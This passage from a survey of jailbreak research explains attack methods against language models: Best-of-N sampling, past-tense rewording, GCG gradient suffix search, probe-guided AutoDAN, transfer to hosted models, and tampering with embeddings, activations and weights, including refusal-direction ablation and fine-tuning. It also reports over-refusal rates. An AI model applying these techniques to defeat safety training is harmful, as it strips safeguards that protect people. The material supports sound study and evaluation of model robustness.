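where a and b are constants fitted to each model. That is much slower than the formula for a single request implies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the requests one by one and found that the chance of total failure on each did fall exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average falls more slowly because easy requests give way early and leave the hard ones behind. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears when the set contains enough requests with a chance close to zero, spread in a particular way. Llama 3 8B was an exception to the power law, and they could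 explain that too. Every request eventually worked on it, so it had no such group of very hard requests.

Feng and colleagues describe the spread of chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N this gives

success rate ≈ 1 − C N⁻ᵅ

where C depends on α and β. With α at 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many tries to halve the share of requests that still hold out. With α at 0.25, it takes sixteen times as many. The method that looks best on a single try may therefore fall behind later. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM on the first try and had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

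Predictions much further out are less reliable. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates don't follow a clean power law. Earlier work had also found that growth becomes exponential at large N, which the paper attributes to the limited size of the test sets. This explanation is plausible, since Hughes and colleagues used 159 requests, and the curve depends on a handful of them once the rest have been jailbroken.

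Many of the prompts that Best-of-N finds succeed partly by luck. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted successful prompts, those prompts produced harmful answers only about 20% of the time. The random changes had made harmful answers more likely, but most answers were still not harmful.

### Why a change of tense can be enough

Rewording requests in the past tense shows more about what refusal training teaches than random spelling changes, which leave a request's meaning alone. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned requests for harmful instructions into questions about how people had done the same thing in the past. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 20 versions of each of 100 requests and counted the attack on a request as successful if any version worked.

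On GPT-4o, success rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%, and a single rewording succeeded on 57% of requests. Success rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. A stricter judge lowered the rates for GPT-4o and Claude to 65% and 25%. The attack worked best on requests about hacking and fraud and less well on those about harassment and sexual content, perhaps because the latter contain telltale words in any tense. It was also less effective on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem glorifying a particular event.

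Questions about the future worked less well, at 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests phrased as future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat history as more benign. Summaries of the reasoning by OpenAI's o1-preview give some support to the second explanation. They often described a question as potentially harmful, but the model then answered because the question was historical. Its answers tended to be less useful to an attacker than the other models' answers.

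Developers can't include every wording of every harmful request in the training data, so they depend on the model to generalise from examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that refusal tends to carry over to other languages but not to the past tense. This may be because a translated request is still a request for the same thing, while a question about the past looks like the history questions that models learn to answer.

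Once someone has found that a model answers harmful requests put in the past tense, it is easy to train the model to refuse them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with different amounts of ordinary conversation, and tested it on 50 other requests.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Attack success, past tense | Over-refusal |
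|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model learned to refuse past-tense requests it had never seen, so it had lacked examples rather than the ability to recognise the harm. It also refused harmless requests on similar topics more often. These models date from 2024, and developers have had plenty of time to add past-tense examples, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting problem is that developers can only add examples of rewordings that someone has already thought of.

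### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

An attacker with the model's weights can use gradients to estimate which changes to a prompt will help. The best-known method for doing this is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It leaves the harmful request unchanged, appends a suffix of arbitrary tokens, and improves the suffix one token at a time.

The method first needs a measure of progress. Harmful answers can take many forms, so Zou and colleagues aim only for the opening, a sentence in which the model agrees to do what the user asked. They minimise the loss

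L = −log p(y | x, s)

where x is the request, s the suffix and y the compliant opening. As earlier experiments with prefilled answers showed, a model that starts to comply usually continues. The opening has to repeat the request, because a target of "Sure" alone would also reward a suffix that changes the subject to something harmless.

The loss measures improvements that don't show up in the generated text. If a new suffix raises the probability of the compliant opening from 0.001 to 0.01, the loss falls from 6.9 to 4.6, even though the model would still refuse almost every time.

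Next, the method has to choose which token to change. With a vocabulary of 152,000 and a suffix of 20 tokens, there are about 3 million ways to change a single token, and testing them all would take 3 million runs of the model for one small step. The gradient gives a quick estimate for every one of them from a single backward pass:

change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

Here e_old is the embedding of the current token, e_new is the embedding of its possible replacement, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. For example, if e_old is (1, 0), e_new is (0, 1) and g is (0.5, −1), then e_new − e_old is (−1, 1), and its dot product with g is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5. The swap would therefore lower the loss by an estimated 1.5.

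This estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate along the line from the old token's embedding to the new one's. Let t be the position on that line, with t = 0 at the old token and t = 1 at the new one, and suppose the true loss is 3 − 1.5t + 2t². At t = 0 the loss is 3 and its slope is −1.5, so the estimate is 3 − 1.5t. At t = 0.1, the estimate of 2.85 is close to the true loss of 2.87. But no token exists at t = 0.1, so the attacker has to go all the way to t = 1. The estimate predicts that this swap will lower the loss from 3 to 1.5, but it raises the loss to 3.5.

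GCG therefore uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes the gradient at every position in the suffix and lists the replacements with the best estimates at each.
2. It picks several hundred swaps at random from these lists.
3. It runs the model on each resulting prompt to get the true loss.
4. It keeps the prompt with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

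The third step takes most of the computing time and accounts for the budget of 256,000 tests per request. Computing the gradient takes much less time because one backward pass serves hundreds of candidates.

In Zou and colleagues' comparisons of GCG with older methods, the details of the search made a large difference to the success rate. In the hardest test, the attacker had to make the model produce an exact harmful sentence. GCG succeeded for 88% of sentences on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt uses the same estimate and tests the same number of candidates, but it commits to one position before each round. It succeeded for 25% and 3%. PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous stand-ins for tokens, never succeeded.

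A suffix can reach a low loss and still fail to jailbreak the model. On Llama-2, suffixes tailored to individual requests worked 56% of the time. A single suffix optimised on 25 requests together worked on 84% of 100 new requests, possibly because a suffix that has to work for many requests can't rely on the quirks of one.

GCG is no longer the strongest method of its kind. *Claudini*, presented at ICML 2026, gave AI coding agents a library of more than 30 attack algorithms and asked them to design better ones within a fixed computing budget. The best new algorithm succeeded on up to 80% of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear requests against OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. The agents developed their algorithms on unrelated models, so the improvement wasn't specific to the target.

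### Search guided by a refusal probe

White-box access also allows a search that needs no gradients from the target. The attacker can read the model's activations and check whether it seems about to refuse. Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations while the model itself stays fixed. In its simplest form it computes

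probability of refusal = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation at the last token of the prompt, σ the logistic function, and w and b are learned. The vector w is a direction in activation space, like the refusal direction, but the attacker only reads the activation along it and changes nothing.

Collu and colleagues trained probes for each layer on about 10,000 prompts, half of them requests that a model should refuse. The best probes in the first half of each model classified more than 99% of new prompts correctly. A search can therefore run each candidate prompt only as far as the probe's layer, read the probe and move on to the next candidate.

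They built this into AutoDAN, an existing method that improves prompts by a process like natural selection. AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak, makes many variants by replacing words with synonyms, scores them, and breeds the next generation from the best. The original score is the probability of a compliant opening, much as in GCG, and computing it requires running the whole model. The new version uses the probe to score each variant, and a lower predicted probability of refusal gives a better score. It runs the full model only on the best few variants, and a judge decides whether any of the answers is a jailbreak.

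| Model | Handwritten prompt alone | AutoDAN | Probe-guided, middle layer | Time per round, AutoDAN | Time per round, probe-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 34% | 100% | 96% | 0.69 s | 0.51 s |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 4% | 87% | 84% | 0.80 s | 0.48 s |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0% | 89% | 82% | 17.44 s | 4.79 s |

The figures are for the simplest type of probe at the tenth layer. On the two small models, probes at the first or second layer were even faster and about as successful. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe at the first layer succeeded on only about 30% of requests, so the activations there didn't yet hold a useful signal.

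Collu and colleagues also reversed the objective on the two small models, so that the search favoured prompts the probe rated *more* likely to be refused. Success rates stayed between 89% and 99%. Almost any series of synonym swaps worked on these models, and the probe's scores hardly mattered. The gap between early and middle layers suggests that the scores did matter on the larger model, but they didn't run the reversed test there.

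Even an accurate probe may partly detect harmful topics rather than refusal, because the training labels mark which requests a model ought to refuse, and models differ in what they actually refuse. The probe also saves time per round, but the number of rounds AutoDAN needs varies a lot. Collu and colleagues tested the idea only with AutoDAN. Still, on the large model, which is the more realistic case, the probe cut the time per round by up to 72% with a modest drop in attack success.

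### How prompts found on open models reach closed ones

A prompt found with gradients or a probe is ordinary text, so attackers can also try it on closed models, whereas a change to one model's internal vectors has no ready-made equivalent in another.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two small open models, and tested them on hosted models with 388 harmful requests. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, which may explain why OpenAI's models were the most vulnerable. As optimisation continued, the loss on the source models kept falling, but success on the hosted models rose and then declined. This suggests that the suffixes were becoming too specialised to the source models.

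This kind of transfer is unreliable. Existing GCG suffixes from Vicuna worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% to GPT-4o when Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried them a year later. Readable prompts can transfer better. Chao and colleagues tested GPT-4 with prompts that had worked on Vicuna, and 27% of PAIR's succeeded, compared with 4% of GCG's. On GPT-3.5, however, GCG's did slightly better.

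To measure how far the refusal direction explains transfer, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes for each of two small models and used 100 existing ones for each of two larger models. They computed three properties of the activations:

- The refusal signal of the request, which is how far its activation extends along the refusal direction before the attacker adds a suffix.
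- The push, which is how much the suffix reduces that signal.
- The sideways shift, which is how far the suffix moves the activation at right angles to the refusal direction.

With the refusal direction (0.8, 0.6) from the earlier example, a request at (6, 2) has a refusal signal of 6. If a suffix moves the activation to (1, 3), the signal falls to 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6, a push of 3.4. The component at right angles goes from −2 to 1.8, a sideways shift of 3.8.

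Ball, Hasrati and colleagues used all three in a logistic regression to predict whether a given suffix works on a given request to the same model. The coefficients below are standardised, so one of 0.88 means that a one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the odds of success by e⁰·⁸⁸, or about 2.4, when the other properties are at their averages.

| Property | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
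|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal of the request | −1.43 | −1.37 | −0.22 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Push away from refusal | 2.46 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.88 |
| Sideways shift | 0.17 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

The push had the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where the coefficient for the request's own refusal signal was slightly larger. The three properties leave a lot unexplained, especially on Vicuna, where the regression fitted poorly.

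There is less evidence on transfer between models. For suffixes made on Llama-3.2 and tried on Qwen, all three properties had significant effects in the same directions as above. So few suffixes made on Qwen worked on Llama-3.2 that the regression showed no significant effects. Suffixes therefore transferred better from Llama-3.2, the harder target, to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama-3.2.

To test whether these properties contribute to success rather than only correlate with it, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues added a reward for one of the properties to GCG's loss. On Llama-3.2, a moderate reward for the push raised the share of successful combinations of suffix and request from 1.4% to 2.1%, and a moderate reward for the sideways shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. Stronger rewards lowered success below the starting level. The sideways-shift result is based on 29 and 53 successes out of 2,000,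 so the effects are large enough to support the correlations but too small to matter much in practice.

Besides these properties of prompts and suffixes, the choice of source model matters. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied it in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten answers, and the prompt counts as a success if its best score reaches a threshold.

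To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, its neighbours. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, they would share 50 out of 150 pairs per prompt, a similarity of 0.33. Using only harmless prompts keeps refusal out of the measurement.

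The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Predictions were not poor for any very similar pair, and they were good for some dissimilar pairs too. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer. They fine-tuned a source model to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests, and added the source model's own refusals to preserve its safety training. For example, training Qwen-2.5 14B to imitate Gemma-2 27B raised their similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Across all three pairs of models, jailbreaks that were strong on the source model became more effective on the target. GCG suffixes optimised on the fine-tuned source model also transferred better than those optimised on the original.

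An attacker could in principle prepare this way without sending the target any harmful requests, so its provider would have little to notice. But all three targets in the experiment were open models used in place of closed ones, and the largest had 27 billion weights. Angell and colleagues didn't test the method on a hosted commercial model, where the provider may also filter requests and answers.

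## Changing embeddings, activations or weights directly

An attacker who runs a model on their own hardware can change its embeddings, activations or weights until it complies, which is usually much easier than finding a prompt that works.

The earlier example of a token swap shows why. The loss along the line from the old token's embedding to the new one's was 3 − 1.5t + 2t². An attacker limited to text had to go to t = 1, where the loss was 3.5, higher than at the start. With write access to the embedding, an attacker can stop anywhere on the line, including at t = 0.375, where the slope, −1.5 + 4t, is zero and the loss is about 2.72. From there, the attacker can compute a new gradient and move in another direction.

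The gradient is exact at each new point, and its predictions stay accurate over small steps. The embedding attacker can therefore adjust every position at once, without having to test hundreds of candidates per round.

Every text prompt is a sequence of embedding vectors, so the lowest loss over all vector sequences of a given length can't be higher than the lowest loss over all prompts of that length, and it may be far lower.

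### Embeddings

In 2024, when most jailbreak research was about text, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, measured how much this freedom helps. They kept the model's weights fixed, appended a block of free vectors e to the embeddings of a harmful request, and repeated the update

e ← e − α · sign(∇L)

Here L is the loss on a compliant opening, as in GCG, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each component of the gradient, so every number in e changes by the same amount. Schwinn and colleagues did not limit how far the vectors could move.

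The attack obtained harmful answers to 100% of requests on Vicuna, Mistral and Llama-2, and on two models with a defence called circuit breakers. It took 1.1 to 1.4 seconds on average, depending on the model, while each text attack in the comparison took more than 200. The 100% figure is somewhat generous, because Schwinn and colleagues counted the attack on a request as successful if the answer was harmful at any of 20 points during the optimisation.

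They also optimised one block of vectors on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. On Llama-2, the block worked for 91.6% of the test requests after 20 steps. Fine-tuning the same model for 50 steps gave 88.8%.

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that extra optimised embeddings, or soft tokens, can make a model output text it was never trained on. In Llama models, one soft token could produce a string of 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400. A Llama-2 model that had not been trained on a set of facts about fictional authors needed 3.07 soft tokens on average to output them, and a copy fine-tuned on those facts needed 2.95. The attack's success therefore gave no evidence of whether the model had learned the facts.

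By a rough count, a single embedding can hold enough information to make this possible. An embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A string of 150 characters drawn at random from 94 symbols contains about 983 bits. A real token, chosen from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000, supplies only about 15 bits.

Chen and colleagues say their findings also apply to jailbreaks, but how strongly they apply depends on what the attacker optimises for. In their experiments, the attacker already had the full text and optimised for a target that included it. Schwinn and colleagues optimised only for the compliant opening, so any instructions that followed had to come from the model. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether those instructions were correct.

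Another of their experiments did check whether answers were correct, using a version of Llama-2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The target openings contained no answers, yet the share of questions the model answered correctly rose from 3.6% to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%. However, the attack again had 20 chances per question, and sampling 100 varied answers without changing any embeddings reached 27.8%. The experiment is good evidence that the model still had the knowledge, but weaker evidence that recovering it required an embedding attack.

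### Activations

An attacker can optimise a change to the activations in the same way, or compute one from examples, as in ablating the refusal direction. The answer-forcing objection is weak against this ablation. The attacker computes the direction without any harmful answers and uses the same one for every request, and a single direction can't contain the answers to many different harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues' benchmark results showed that ablation also leaves most of the model's abilities intact.

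Stronger interventions can do more damage. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to begin every answer by stating the intention behind the request. Answers to harmful and harmless requests then start in much the same way, so the difference between their average activations, which defines the refusal direction, is smaller. Ablating that direction jailbroke these models much less often than ordinary models. Subtracting a large multiple of it from the activations (h′ = h − αr) still jailbroke them on a significant proportion of requests.

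Yeo and colleagues then tested how much knowledge the jailbroken models retained, using 300 multiple-choice questions per subject from WMDP, which serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Model and attack | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama, ablation | 70.7% → 74.3% | 51.7% → 53.7% | 56.7% → 57.7% |
| Intent-trained Llama, strong subtraction | 70.3% → 60.7% | 51.7% → 45.3% | 47.0% → 41.3% |
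| Ordinary Qwen, ablation | 72.7% → 73.0% | 53.3% → 52.3% | 52.3% → 51.3% |
| Intent-trained Qwen, strong subtraction | 69.7% → 66.7% | 50.0% → 48.3% | 50.3% → 43.3% |

Strong subtraction lowered accuracy in all six cases, by 1.7 to 9.6 points, while ablation hardly changed it. With 300 questions, the smallest drops could be due to chance. Even the largest drop left Llama at 60.7% in biology, far above the 25% expected from guessing, and Yeo and colleagues call the protection limited. They didn't try strong subtraction on the ordinary models, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop came from the stronger subtraction and how much from the training.

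An attacker may not need the stronger push. When Yeo and colleagues swapped the refusal directions of ordinary models and models with the extra training, attacks using the ordinary model's direction still had a high success rate. Someone who has the model from before the extra training could compute the direction from that model.

Text jailbreaks can damage answers too. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports losses of up to 91% in the usefulness of jailbroken models, with no clear link to how often the jailbreak works. The loss seems to be smaller in stronger models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 28 text jailbreaks caused an average loss of 33.1% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% in Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. A jailbreak therefore can't be relied on to make a capable model useless, though these results don't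 cover changes to activations.

Changing activations can also weaken refusal by accident. Developers sometimes add a direction, called a steering vector, to a model's activations to give it a particular trait or style. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) tested this on six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Steering a 14-billion-weight Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple text attack raised it to 80%. Steering towards some other traits made models safer. The size and sign of the effect correlated with the steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction.

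*Steering Externalities* (2026) describes two ways the added vector can weaken refusal: it moves the activations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, and it makes refusal openings less likely at the first few tokens. According to *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), earlier work found that removing the refusal direction from a steering vector doesn't fully restore safety. The paper's method instead learns which direction to remove, searching for one whose removal preserves both refusal and the intended effect of the steering. The incomplete recovery in the earlier work fits the evidence that refusal has more than one component.

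### Weights

Fine-tuning attacks use the same procedure as refusal training. The attacker replaces the refusals in the training pairs with compliant answers and minimises the same loss. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to form the corrected matrix W′ = W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 correction, the attacker trains about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

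*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of such attacks. It tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, searching for the best settings for each attack on each model. Answers were scored with StrongREJECT, which here gives each answer a score from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it is. To exclude attacks that broke the model, the study kept only those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%.

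For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training data with jailbreak prompts, was usually the most effective and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. In preliminary tests, the larger models Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B were no safer, scoring between 0.86 and 0.93. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful, so a developer can weaken refusal unintentionally.

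Without the 10% limit, the fine-tuning attack with the highest harmfulness score cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The attacked model would comply with almost any request, but its help would be much less useful.

Hossain and colleagues found embedding attacks comparatively mild on models with 7 to 8 billion weights, whereas Schwinn and colleagues had found them stronger than fine-tuning. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Schwinn and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if at least one of 20 answers was harmful, while StrongREJECT scores are low for vague or unconvincing answers. Hossain and colleagues also searched much harder for good fine-tuning settings.

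### Tampering compared with text attacks

Changing a model's internals could also help test models that only accept text. Testers can't try every prompt, so failing to find a jailbreak doesn't show that none exists. If attacks on internals usually do at least as well as the best text attack, they give a more cautious estimate than text attacks do of what a future attacker might achieve.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this idea on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They ran five text attacks: GCG, its predecessor AutoPrompt, BEAST (which searches for fluent suffixes), a form of PAIR, and a handwritten prompt. They compared these with six attacks they group as model tampering: changing embeddings, changing activations, pruning (deleting the least important weights), LoRA on harmless text, LoRA aimed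 at the suppressed behaviour, and full fine-tuning with the same aim. They optimised each attack to work on any prompt, not just one question, so that it couldn't succeed by forcing out a particular answer.

#### Unlearned knowledge

Most of the experiments concerned unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of teaching it to refuse. Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge and saved eight versions of the model during each training run. Adding one published model gave them 65 models in total. They measured accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP. The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the methods, with each model's general conversation score out of 10.

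| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best text attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Text attacks raised accuracy by only two points against representation rerouting, but tampering raised it by 40. The only method that resisted tampering had ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation.

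Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. Che and colleagues report that 16 or fewer training steps were enough to reverse every unlearning method that kept the model useful, recovering more than 30 points of accuracy. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

That step also counters the objection that fine-tuning might teach the model the missing knowledge. It used 64 texts from *non-hazardous* biology papers, and one small update on these could hardly teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology. It is much more likely that the knowledge was still in the weights and the update made it accessible again.

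Tampering also used less computation. Che and colleagues used 600 forward and 600 backward passes for each embedding or activation attack, and 1 to 16 of each for most fine-tuning attacks. GCG took 5,120 to 25,600 forward passes. These counts are only a rough guide because text length varied between passes.

To find out whether the attacks exploited related weaknesses, Che and colleagues measured how much each of the 11 attacks increased the accuracy of each of the 65 models. They then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that account for most of the variation in the data, and gave more weight to models that had unlearned well. Three components explained 89% of the variation, much more than they would have if every attack had exploited a separate weakness. The first component mainly separated the two fine-tuning attacks aimed at biology from all the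 others, so even related attacks weren't interchangeable. The models are also less varied than 65 separately trained models would be, since 64 of them are snapshots from eight training runs.

Embedding changes, activation changes, pruning and harmless fine-tuning were more successful on models where the text attacks were more successful. Fine-tuning on biology papers was less useful for ranking models but gave a good upper estimate of the text attacks' success. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five text attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

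A harder test used a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The researchers who prepared the unlearned models had no access to this attack. The correlations were weaker, and only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still clearly correlated with the attack's success. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models, so its success rate is usually an upper bound on the private attack's, but not a guaranteed one.

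Tampering results also improved predictions of the *worst* text attack on a model. With four attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among them raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results didn't improve predictions of the average text attack, which other text attacks predicted best. Success on WMDP only weakly predicted results on a different biology test from the Institute.

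#### Refusal

There is less evidence on refusal. Che and colleagues tested nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply with everything. They jailbroke all eight refusal-trained models, and fine-tuning did better than the best of the five text attacks on each of them. It did not do better on the model that already complied.

Three components explained 96% of the variation, but this is less impressive than the 89% for unlearning, because a table with nine rows can have at most eight components. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the success rates of tampering and the five text attacks, but nine models are too few to show whether one exists. Tampering did correlate well with Cascade, a private multi-turn attack by the company Haize Labs. But its success rate didn't generally exceed Cascade's, so testing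 a model against single-turn tampering may not be enough to judge its resistance to attacks over long conversations.

The results show clearly that someone with a model's weights can remove its refusal safeguard. They are much weaker evidence that tampering can predict which text attacks will work.

### Why internal changes rarely transfer

A text prompt found on one model sometimes works on another, but a vector usually doesn't. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain this with two networks that behave identically but store information differently.

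Suppose the first network complies when the first number in an activation is positive and refuses otherwise. A harmful request gives (−2, 5), so the network refuses. The attacker adds (3, 0), which changes the activation to (1, 5), and the network complies. The second network stores the same two numbers in the opposite order and complies when the second is positive. The same request gives (5, −2), and adding (3, 0) changes it to (8, −2), so the network still refuses. A text prompt that moves the first network's activation to (1, 5) moves the second's to (5, 1), so both networks comply.

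More generally, let the first network's output be w · h, and let the second use rotated activations. If the attacker picks the most effective change for the first network, then

effect on second network / effect on first network = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. For a random rotation, the average of this ratio is zero, so the change is as likely to strengthen refusal as to weaken it. The ratio's typical size is about √(2/πH), where H is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions this is about 0.012, so around 99% of the effect disappears.

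Real models differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments. They optimised blocks of soft tokens on eight language models and tried each block on other models with embeddings of the same length. Most blocks had little or no effect on the other models. If the embeddings differ in length, an attacker must convert the vectors before inserting them.

The same attack did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved versions along the way, giving them 13 models including the original. Soft tokens made on one version often worked just as well on the others. The average cosine similarity between these models' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models developed independently. This contrast between related and unrelated models is what the theory predicts,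 although the optimisation gave very different results between runs, even on the source model, and Gupta and colleagues say this limits their conclusions.

Failed transfer matters little to someone attacking open models, because making a new perturbation takes seconds. An ordinary user can't send a vector to a hosted model at all, so the attacker has to turn the perturbation into text. Schwinn and colleagues found that replacing each optimised vector with the nearest real token didn't work. They had more success asking a perturbed Llama-2 to write jailbreak prompts, which the unmodified model generally refused to do. With 200 prompts for each new request, they obtained harmful answers to 43.6% of requests.

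## How large the gap is and what distorts its measurement

Extra access can't lower the best success rate an attacker could reach, because the attacker can ignore it. How much it raises the rate in practice is harder to establish. In comparisons on the same model, attacks on the model's internals had a success rate 70 percentage points higher than the best single text attack in one case and more than 20 points lower in another. Part of that spread comes from how researchers run and score the attacks.

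### What more access guarantees

Let A be a set of attacks, and let V(A) be the highest success rate an attacker could reach by using the best attack in A for each request. If another set B contains everything in A, then

V(A) ≤ V(B)

because any request that falls to an attack in A also falls to the same attack in B.

Access to a model's internals does not expand the set of prompts an attacker can send, so V is the same for an attacker with gradients and one with only a chat window. They differ only in how many working prompts they find. Suppose a working jailbreak prompt exists for 90 of 100 requests. In a week, an attacker who rewords requests by hand finds 20 of these prompts, and an attacker with gradients finds 60. V is 90% in both cases, and the attacker working by hand could catch up with enough time.

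This argument applies to levels of access, not to particular methods. GCG changes only a suffix, while PAIR rewrites the whole request, so each searches prompts that the other does not. Either can succeed more often, even though only GCG uses gradients.

An attacker who can alter a model's internals can still send any prompt, and can combine it with any change to the embeddings, activations or weights, including no change. This enlarges the set of attacks, so V is at least as high as for text alone. This doesn't hold if the attacker has to keep the prompt fixed. Researchers often allow only small changes around the embeddings or activations of the original requests. That set excludes rewordings, so a model could resist every attack in it and still answer the same question in the past tense. Ablating one refusal direction on unmodified requests is narrower still, because it is a single attack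 per request and may not beat a good text attack.

Nobody can observe V directly. A test reports something closer to

measured rate = V(A) − share of requests the search missed + net error of the judge

Weak attacks and small budgets make the search miss more, and the judge's errors can push the rate either way.

### Attacks on the same models

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose a defence, but their results for undefended models also allow a useful comparison of attacks, because they tested every attack on the same models and used the same judge. They took 200 harmful requests from two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. They optimised GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against each model separately. FlipAttack, a black-box method, needs no optimisation. It scrambles the order of the request and asks the model to restore it and carry it out.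 For four of the models, they also sent the unmodified requests after ablating the refusal direction, once using the averaged direction and once using a learned one.

| Model | Request alone | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | FlipAttack | Ablation, averaged | Ablation, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 58.0% | 3.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 66.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.5% | 17.5% | 0.0% | 18.5% | 23.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |
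| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0% | 59.5% | 89.5% | 31.0% | 21.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.5% | 40.0% | 81.0% | 32.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 46.0% | 19.0% | 27.0% | 61.0% | – | – |
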